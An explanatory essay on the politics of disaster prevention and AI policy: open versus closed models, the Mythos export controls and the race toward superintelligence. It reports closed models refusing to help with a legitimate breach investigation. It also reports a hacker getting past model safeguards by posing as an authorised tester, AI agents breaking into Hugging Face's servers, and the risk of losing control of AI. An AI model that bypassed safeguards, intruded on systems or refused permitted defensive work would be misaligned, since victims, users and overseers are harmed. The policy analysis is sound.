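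Yet preparedness spending seems to have saved much more than it cost. A 1 per cent rise in this spending over two four-year election cycles lowered damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49.4 million in one cycle, or about $7.37 per dollar. Counting later cycles, and allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

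These figures are uncertain. The study's margin of error runs from under $2 to about $13 saved per dollar in the first cycle. The figures are also averages, so the next project may save less than those the government has already funded. But even the low end is more than a dollar, and from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

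Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years, so simple short-sightedness does not explain the voting pattern. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not money for shared purposes such as clearing debris, perhaps because people notice a cheque more than a public service.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reject the conclusion that voters do not want prevention. Their definition of prevention is broad and includes warning systems and training. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent would put prevention before relief and 20 per cent would put relief first. Participants also rated an imaginary governor who either had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters or had refused to do so. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's chances 3.3 times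 as much as spending more on relief.

Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of legislature-referred measures on all subjects. One more defeat would have put the figure below average, so this shows only that prevention is not unusually unpopular.

The two studies' results may differ because everyone in the survey learned what the governor had spent, whereas few real voters hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may want prevention but not know when they are getting it. If so, a president still gains little from funding prevention unless he can make it visible to voters. The survey is weaker evidence of how people actually vote, since its participants were not a random sample and did not have to pay the hypothetical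 tax rise.

Politicians may also misjudge voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than about preparedness. Some players in the geoengineering game made a similar mistake when they turned down a free remedy because they misread their fellow citizens. A false belief about voters can therefore reduce effort, as can one about the hazard.

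In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that voters are unlikely to punish prevention spending if it is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is well explained. Those conditions exclude some of the hardest cases, such as carbon taxes, on which the parties are far apart.

Fear of blame can have a similar effect. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A minister who closes a border imposes visible losses on a known date, while one who never proposes closing it may escape notice and, if the hazard arrives, can say that nobody could have stopped it.

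Officials in one regional office of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the agency's growing focus on relief was partly a response to criticism. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had concentrated on the failure to help victims afterwards. Between the election cycles ending in 1988 and 2004, federal relief rose from $5.00 to $68.18 per person, while preparedness spending, excluding firefighting, fell from $1.41 to $0.53. These recollections from one office are weak evidence of what caused the shift, and Healy and Malhotra attribute the final drop in preparedness spending to the new priority given to terrorism.

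Fear of blame can also lead governments to keep trying to prevent a risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government invested heavily in airport security, which passengers can see and would blame the government for if it failed.

Organised interests matter because the costs of prevention often fall on a few people and its benefits on many. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five factories £20 million each and save ten million people £30 each. It would save £300 million for £100 million, but the factories will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone will write a letter over £30. Adaptation can attract organised support, because firms that build sea walls profit from the work. But some industries want prevention. Australia's beekeepers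 stood to gain from eradicating varroa, and their industry had a seat on the body that ran the campaign.

A plan can also outlast the reasons for it if nobody is responsible for reviewing it. This happened with Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy, which was still in place when Covid-19 arrived. By contrast, Australia's pest agreement requires a committee to advise on whether eradication is still feasible.

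Neglect can keep a fatalistic plan in place, but it can also stop a government from carrying out an ambitious one. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the US government set out to strengthen the levees around New Orleans by 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Even after Katrina, public attention soon faded. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairing the flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent called hurricane protection their top concern. The difference between the questions probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

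### Hirschman on futility

The idea that futility can serve as an excuse owes much to the economist Albert Hirschman. In a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), he described three arguments that opponents of reform had used since the French Revolution. The perversity thesis is that a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim. The futility thesis is that it will change only the surface of society. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger some earlier achievement. He developed all three in his 1991 book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction*.

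Hirschman was writing about civil rights, the vote and the welfare state, but his explanation of these arguments' appeal also applies to hazards. People who dislike a reform with a popular aim usually endorse the aim and argue that the reform will not achieve it. Almost no one wants floods or epidemics, so someone who opposes efforts to prevent them has an incentive to say that prevention will fail.

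Hirschman noted that progressives also use the futility argument against conservative governments. The political theorist John Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, points to a progressive version in Hirschman's book, the claim that it is futile to resist the march of history.

Hirschman also observed that one person can hardly claim both that a measure will backfire and that it will have no effect. This suggests a way to check a government's motives. If a ministry says in March that a quarantine would change nothing and in April that it would make the epidemic worse, the ministry may just not want one.

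Pessimism can help to bring about what it predicts. According to Dunn, Italian social scientists argued in the late nineteenth century that democracy would make no real difference to who held power. Hirschman thought that the wider literature disparaging democracy might share responsibility for democracy's collapse in Italy and Germany between the wars. If so, he wrote, it was history's most striking self-fulfilling prophecy. It is hard to show that books brought down governments, and Hirschman did not blame the Italians' argument alone.

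Treating a hazard as inevitable can help bring it about. In 2020, for example, Britain's lack of mass testing helped make the containment of Covid-19 fail. But a gloomy prediction can also help prevent what it predicts, as Kennedy's forecast of nuclear proliferation may have done by encouraging negotiations.

### When a futility claim is true

An argument can be convenient and still be true. A hostile article in the Mises Review quotes Hirschman's later admission that finding one of the three arguments he described in a debate does not refute it. Dunn also accepts that such arguments sometimes carry urgent warnings. Some futility claims are true, such as the claim that earthquakes cannot be prevented.

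Hirschman checked such claims against the historical record. In 1936 Colombia passed a land law meant to turn tenant farmers into owners. According to most local accounts, it instead led landlords to evict their tenants. Hirschman concluded that these accounts were wrong and that the law had done some good. He was testing a claim of perversity, but researchers can check a claim of futility the same way.

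The test is whether prevention can still affect the hazard, including when it occurs and how large it is. The case for ending the emerald ash borer quarantine, for example, was weakest on whether the quarantine could delay the beetle's spread.

Past failures are useful evidence if the effort was serious, but supporters of prevention can blame any failure on too little effort. Both sides should therefore say in advance what result would change their minds. Australia's guidance on animal diseases does something similar by naming a new vaccine as a possible reason to reconsider a decision to stop.

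Another check is whether people apply the argument consistently. A minister who calls a 0.2 per cent cut in emissions pointless, but boasts of cutting benefit fraud by 0.2 per cent, must have a reason other than size for treating the two differently.

Dunn points out that being told an action will do nothing is a much weaker reason to avoid it than being told it will do harm. Even if a measure is useless, the case for dropping it depends on what else the money, staff or public patience it uses could achieve.

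### Which explanation fits the cases?

Infeasibility best explains why Australia ended its varroa campaign. Officials gave up only after a serious attempt, and the bee industry, which wanted eradication, took part in the decision. We can't yet test whether officials would try again if they had new means, because nobody has found a way to eradicate an established varroa population.

Discouragement is the best explanation for Britain's lack of mass testing in 2020. The 2011 strategy was written years earlier, by planners with no obvious interest in letting a virus spread, and the government built testing capacity once ministers changed their minds. But the failure to contain swine flu in 2009 had given planners some real evidence that containment was infeasible, and a plan without mass testing was also cheaper. Public documents do not show how much the saving mattered. Excuse or plain reluctance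 better explains the delays of autumn 2020, because by then ministers knew that restrictions worked.

The 2018 fuel-economy statement looks most like an excuse, because the president promised to revisit the standards before the agency published its estimate of a tiny effect on temperature. The federal government also weakened and then removed its limits on vehicle emissions even as clean energy became cheaper. The excuse need not have been dishonest, since officials may have sincerely thought that the standards made cars too expensive and used the futility argument to support a conclusion they had reached for that reason.

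The nuclear case counts against the idea that pessimism alone lowers effort. Some officials who thought the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable also saw advantages in an Indian or Japanese bomb, which is what we would expect if the belief were an excuse for doing less. But the Gilpatric Committee was just as worried about the spread and asked for a greater effort to stop it. People seem to be discouraged only when they believe that nothing would work, not merely that the hazard is likely.

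Historians can judge motives in the nuclear case because they can read the officials' private memoranda. For recent decisions they mostly have public justifications, which officials write with courts and voters in mind. The experiments with explanatory videos suggest that citizens support a policy more when they think it works, so believing that prevention is hopeless probably does discourage voters. A comparable test for ministries might come from an unexpected invention, such as a cheap trap that wipes out a pest. Researchers could then see which officials who had called eradication hopeless asked to buy the trap.

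## Should governments assume that dangerous AI capabilities will spread?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can find software flaws that attackers could use to break into hospitals, banks and power grids. They may also help people make biological weapons. Governments can try to keep these capabilities from criminals and terrorists (nonproliferation), or prepare for such people to get them (adaptation, which writers on AI often call resilience).

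Governments can fairly safely assume that any given AI capability will spread eventually, but assuming that nobody can affect how soon is much less safe. A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time.

### Why AI capabilities are hard to contain

The first model to reach a given level of skill is expensive to build, but others soon reach the same level for much less. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3 required.

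Models also get cheaper to run. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimates that the cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (small pieces of text) in three years, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of the most advanced models within a year or less.

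Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes the cost of reaching the frontier, which rises, from the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, which falls. A terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack. Suppose training such a model costs $100 million today and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. In four years it will cost about $1.2 million, and officials who could once watch a handful of companies will have to watch thousands.

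Toner compares this to a world in which, unlike in ours, making a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The other difficulty is that some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them privately. A company with a closed model can monitor users, block them or withdraw the model, because people can use it only through the company's systems. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight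 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the cyberattack or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Closed models are not secure either. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a not very skilled hacker in Addis Ababa used two closed American models to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he was doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, they flagged only ten violations, and each time he reworded his request and carried on.

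### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models is a rough guide to how long a new capability stays under its developer's control. In October, Epoch AI researchers Lee and Barry (2026) measured this lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on their index, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this put it between an OpenAI model from March (157) and one from April (162).

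Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability and found a much shorter lag in December. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
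| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Mid-2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, best open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because open models are further behind at some skills than at others. Epoch AI estimated a shorter lag for general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) than it later did for cybersecurity. AISI's two results suggest that open models do worse in long attacks with many steps than in short tasks, but AISI tested fewer long attacks and considers that comparison weaker.

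The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. If it had, the model's lag in cybersecurity would have been about five months at release, instead of six or seven.

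The best open models are also too large for most people to run. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months, but only for models running in data centres. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3, a leading open model, needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. A hostile state would therefore get a new capability sooner than a criminal with one computer, unless the criminal can rent the chips.

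All these figures compare open models with closed models that companies have announced. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Defenders who hear about a capability while a company is still testing it can therefore have more time than the published lag.

The lag may be shrinking, since AISI had measured 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025. AISI warns that its results do not predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

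### Restrict access or prepare for the spread?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed three nonproliferation measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. As Toner summarises them, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' weights, and technical safeguards would stop models from helping with attacks.

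The case for assuming that dangerous AI capabilities will spread depends on how few attackers could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a model could help anyone start a deadly epidemic, and only one person in ten million would want to. If all eight billion people had the model, 800 of them would try. Defences that stopped 99 per cent of these attempts would still let eight through.

Toner accepts that such attacks are likely and that one could be catastrophic, but she argues that trying to stop the spread forever would require ever more intrusive surveillance and would still fail. She would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available. Governments could use it to help power companies improve their security, fund vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment.

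She would lengthen the buffer by having developers wait a limited time before releasing open versions of the most advanced models, and by improving forecasting so that defenders can start sooner. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many tell her they also want only a year or two's delay, so part of the dispute is about how long the restrictions should last.

Toner also admits that her plan might fail. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive together, or the buffer could be too short to rebuild a power grid's defences. She applies the argument only to misuse. Societies have often adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than people, so she is less confident that adaptation would help if humans lost control of an AI system. That danger is the reason for proposals to ban superintelligence. Controls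 on chip exports may be more useful against it, because training a frontier model still takes a huge computing cluster.

Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to limits on AI capabilities. They divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Limiting capabilities addresses the first two stages, and adaptation addresses the rest.

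Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find (which they call avoidance), train employees to recognise fake emails (defence), and put misleading documents on its servers so that a thief learns less of value (remedy).

Some measures for adapting to the spread of AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, also help prevent attacks. A government that gives up on containing AI models can therefore still do a lot to prevent AI-assisted attacks.

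The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, they argue, a country that relied on restrictions will be unprepared. They also expect the restrictions to grow, because limits on closed models achieve little if open models catch up within months. Officials will then want to license open models too, and might go on to control what researchers can publish.

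They find the history of computer security encouraging. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, then relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Free programs that find software flaws far faster than people have existed for years, and they became mainly tools for defenders. But defenders first went through a painful period in which teenagers could bring down major websites.

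Those precedents are most reassuring where a company can fix a flaw and send the update to millions of people. They are less reassuring for hospitals with old equipment and few security staff, and for biology, where a new vaccine takes months to make and deliver. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many public services are poorly defended. But they argue that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to get without restricting AI. They and Rishi Bommasani argued for resilience again in November 2026.

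Uren goes further, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to put less effort into export bans and compulsory safeguards and more into cybersecurity. He expects that everyone will be able to run a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

This is a futility argument, and it is convincing for ordinary hacking, which no longer needs a frontier model, but weaker for the newest capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American AI company Anthropic revealed in April 2026, scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and in October the best open model was still five points lower. The gap may be imprecise, because some models have taken only a few of the tests. Still, defenders seem to have had at least six months before an open model matched Mythos, and Uren's long-run prediction does not show that this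 time was worthless.

### What is an adaptation buffer worth if nobody uses it?

Suppose hospitals need eight months to repair a set of software flaws. Once criminals have a model that can find the flaws, attacks will cost £100 million a month until the repairs are complete. Criminals will get an open model with this ability four months from now, or seven months from now if developers hold it back.

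| When hospitals start repairs | Model spreads after 4 months | Model spreads after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | £400 million | £100 million |
| Once the model has spread | £800 million | £800 million |

Holding the model back saves £300 million if the hospitals start adapting immediately, but only postpones the damage if they wait. Starting immediately is worth £700 million if the model is held back and £400 million if it isn't. Containment and adaptation are therefore what economists call complements in this example, because each is worth more when combined with the other.

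That changes if the two use the same resources or if a restriction stops the defenders from working. Three events in 2026 show how this can happen.

### Mythos, export controls and the open-weights letter

In April, Anthropic gave a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing the model to the public, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic said that the software industry needed time to prepare.

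Containment helped adaptation in this case, because the companies that could repair the flaws got the model before attackers did. But Anthropic said, in a passage quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*, that defending the world's computer systems "might take years" while AI would advance substantially within months. On that timetable, defenders have to choose what to repair first. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help.

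On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed a much blunter restriction. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It reportedly followed a warning from another company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

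Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. This kept them from attackers but also from defenders, including American ones. Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and the government approved access for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

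Containment and adaptation did compete in this case, because the first order made no exception for defenders. The 26 June exemption shows that the conflict was avoidable. The exemption resembled Project Glasswing, except that the government, rather than the company, approved who could use the model.

The order also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's description of an extraordinary intervention as one that restricts people because of harm that may happen, falls on companies that did not cause it, and bypasses the normal ways of making policy. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology and had previously advised that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

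Unpredictable restrictions on closed models may even speed up the spread of open ones. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, use of American models rose by two-thirds in June while use of Chinese models tripled. The article attributes part of Chinese models' appeal to Washington's unpredictability. But the Chinese models were also much cheaper, and Z.ai released a strong new one that month, so the figures do not show how much the export controls mattered.

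On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. By early August it had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The companies accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and study attacks.

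The companies think that much of the spread is good, whereas Uren thinks that governments cannot stop it. Both views lead to fewer restrictions. American officials held similar views about nuclear weapons in 1964, when some thought their spread was unstoppable and others saw advantages in an Indian bomb. A cheap and reliable way to contain open models would answer Uren's argument but not the companies' argument.

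Some evidence supports the companies' claim. After AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open models to investigate. The closed models it tried had treated the investigation as an attack and refused to help, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But exempting known defenders from such refusals might have solved that problem without giving attackers the same model.

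Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Each side had a commercial interest in its position. Anthropic sells access to closed models, whereas none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

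A developer can slow the spread of an open model without a ban by delaying the release of its weights. In August Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own services first, and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after more safety work. It also said it had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and was notifying their maintainers, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

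American officials who say they cannot contain AI alone are partly predicting what Chinese companies will do. Z.ai's decision suggests that those companies may accept some delay. Two weeks is very little time to repair thousands of flaws, but Washington would lose little by asking for a longer delay.

### Are governments using the time?

Defenders can waste a buffer even after finding a flaw and writing the fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for a web browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. To judge whether its country is ready, a government should therefore measure how many computers have the fix and how quickly they got it.

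It is harder to tell whether governments spend enough on adaptation, because much of the relevant money is in budgets for hospital computers, policing or disease monitoring that may not mention AI. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American policy record on resilience underwhelming. One of the few efforts they mention is a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks, and when they wrote, it was not yet clear whether anyone would act on it.

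In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. This advice is sound, but the hospitals and firms that receive it are left to pay most of the cost. Governments' calls to prepare have been more visible than their spending on preparation, though rising security budgets may have gone unnoticed.

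Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that this is because resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president or minister can restrict a company with a single order. Voters may also give leaders little reason to invest in resilience, since American presidents have gained no detectable votes from spending on disaster preparedness. With AI, restriction could also crowd out resilience, because announcing that the government has restricted access to a dangerous model could make it easier to put off repairing the hospitals.

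### A discovery that two companies kept secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, which OpenAI published, they said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly told the US government. They did not reveal their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

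The companies kept this secrecy while adapting quickly. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the solution is to switch to cryptography based on different mathematics. Standards for this already exist because governments wanted cryptography that could withstand future quantum computers, and the newly discovered weaknesses do not affect those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

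This is close to the best case for an adaptation buffer, because defenders know what to do and can start before attackers have the method. The US National Security Agency has also called for a faster move and described the recent discoveries as a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

The companies also argued from inevitability, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That view suits companies that want to keep developing such models. But the companies did not conclude that secrecy was pointless. Even if a rival will eventually find the same weaknesses, withholding the method may give banks and governments another year to replace their systems.

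Because of the secrecy, outside experts cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and an organisation with thousands of old devices cannot tell which to replace first. Rivals also learned from the announcement that there were weaknesses to find. If the weaknesses affect encryption, new standards will not protect messages that an adversary has already copied and may be able to read later.

Anthropic and OpenAI can set a deadline only for their own systems. Whether the delay protects anyone else depends on how quickly hospitals, banks and government departments make the same change. Those that wait until someone publishes an attack will gain nothing from the delay.

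## Is superintelligence being treated as unstoppable, and does that lower efforts to prevent it?

Banks can adapt to a newly discovered weakness because people still control the computers they need to fix. People might not have that control after superintelligence arrives, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds at almost everything. The main fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, on autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

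Two bills to ban superintelligence define it differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their American bill, includes any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion might cover models that people control well, and today's best models may already come close to meeting it.

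The British bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition is closer to what people fear, but developers may not know whether a system meets it until they have built it. The bill would therefore also let the government restrict "precursors", the resources needed to develop such a system.

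American officials use the word "superintelligence" more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so his remarks about winning it may not refer to machines that surpass people.

### The race argument

The usual case for treating superintelligence as unstoppable has four steps:

1. If one country or company does not build superintelligence, a rival will.
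2. Restraint by one side therefore changes only who builds it first.
3. An agreement to stop would fail, because nobody could check that everyone was keeping it.
4. So governments should try to win the race and prepare for the consequences.

The main objection to step 1 is that a rival's choice depends partly on what others do. China, for example, may want superintelligence partly because it fears the United States will get it first. The news site Common Dreams reports that Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, says China is also concerned about the danger and that it is too early to give up on an international policy. The reply is that a rival may fear the technology less, or trust its own engineers to control it. *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, in The New Republic, reports that China dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings in September.

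Step 2 fails if nobody can control a superintelligence, because then it does not matter who builds it first. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, argues in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. If Chinese companies are three to seven months behind, an American halt would also delay superintelligence by roughly that long, and by more if those companies learn from American models.

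Supporters of the race can reply that control of a superintelligence may depend on how careful its developer is. If a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing control and a careless one has a 30 per cent chance, the world is safer when the careful one builds it first. But that developer has to stay careful while racing.

Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that the industry is easy to watch, which counts against step 3. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of these chips. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city. In one test, the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images.

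But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the computers, which governments may refuse if they see AI as a military asset. Miotti also accepts that within a few years, better algorithms and chips could make such projects too small to monitor. Inspections may therefore not work indefinitely, which strengthens the case for starting them soon.

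Step 4 assumes that the winner could control the system it built, or that preparation would help if the winner could not. Governments can reasonably reply that preparation helps with smaller failures, which are more likely.

### When would a country prefer to stop?

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit from slowing down but whoever slows down alone falls behind. Whether this description is right depends on how likely loss of control is.

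Suppose two countries can each race to build a superintelligence or stop. If one builds it first and controls it, that country gains 100 and the other loses 50. If the builder loses control, both countries lose 1,000. If both stop, nothing changes. Let p be the chance that whoever builds it loses control.

If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 25(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is negative when p is above 2.4 per cent. If only one races, its expected payoff is 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is negative when p is above 9.1 per cent.

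| Chance of losing control | What each country prefers |
|---|---|
| Below 2.4% | A race to a joint halt |
| 2.4% to 9.1% | A joint halt to a race, but it would gain by cheating |
| Above 9.1% | To stop, if it is sure that its rival has stopped |

If its rival is racing, each country does better by racing too, however high the risk of extinction. But if that risk is above 9.1 per cent, neither country would want to break an agreement it trusted the other to keep, so the main obstacle is verification. The 9.1 per cent threshold comes from invented values that treat extinction as ten times as bad as winning is good, and it would be lower for anyone who thought extinction was worse than that.

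People's estimates of the danger vary far more than these thresholds do. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 per cent. Trump calls the danger a hoax. This difference alone could lead them to disagree about whether to stop.

### What officials say

On 14 September, Trump wrote that AI "will not be stopped by brilliantly run Destructive Forces" while he is president, The New Republic reports. He was promising to protect the industry, not predicting that nobody could stop it. Two weeks later, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

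NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* reports that Vice-President JD Vance told AI companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", and then, "If the cat is out of the bag, then build the defensive mechanism". He assumed in the first remark that the companies can stop, then recommended adapting if it is too late. He rejected global governance in either case.

British officials came closest to a futility argument. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had proposed a legal power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model in an emergency. A government spokesperson replied on 11 September that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). The second point is true but does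 not answer the proposal, because a power to shut down a dangerous system in a British data centre could be useful even if it stopped nothing abroad.

In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), "I won't promise that we can stop change." He also argued that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island", and gave this as a reason to seek international agreement.

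On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

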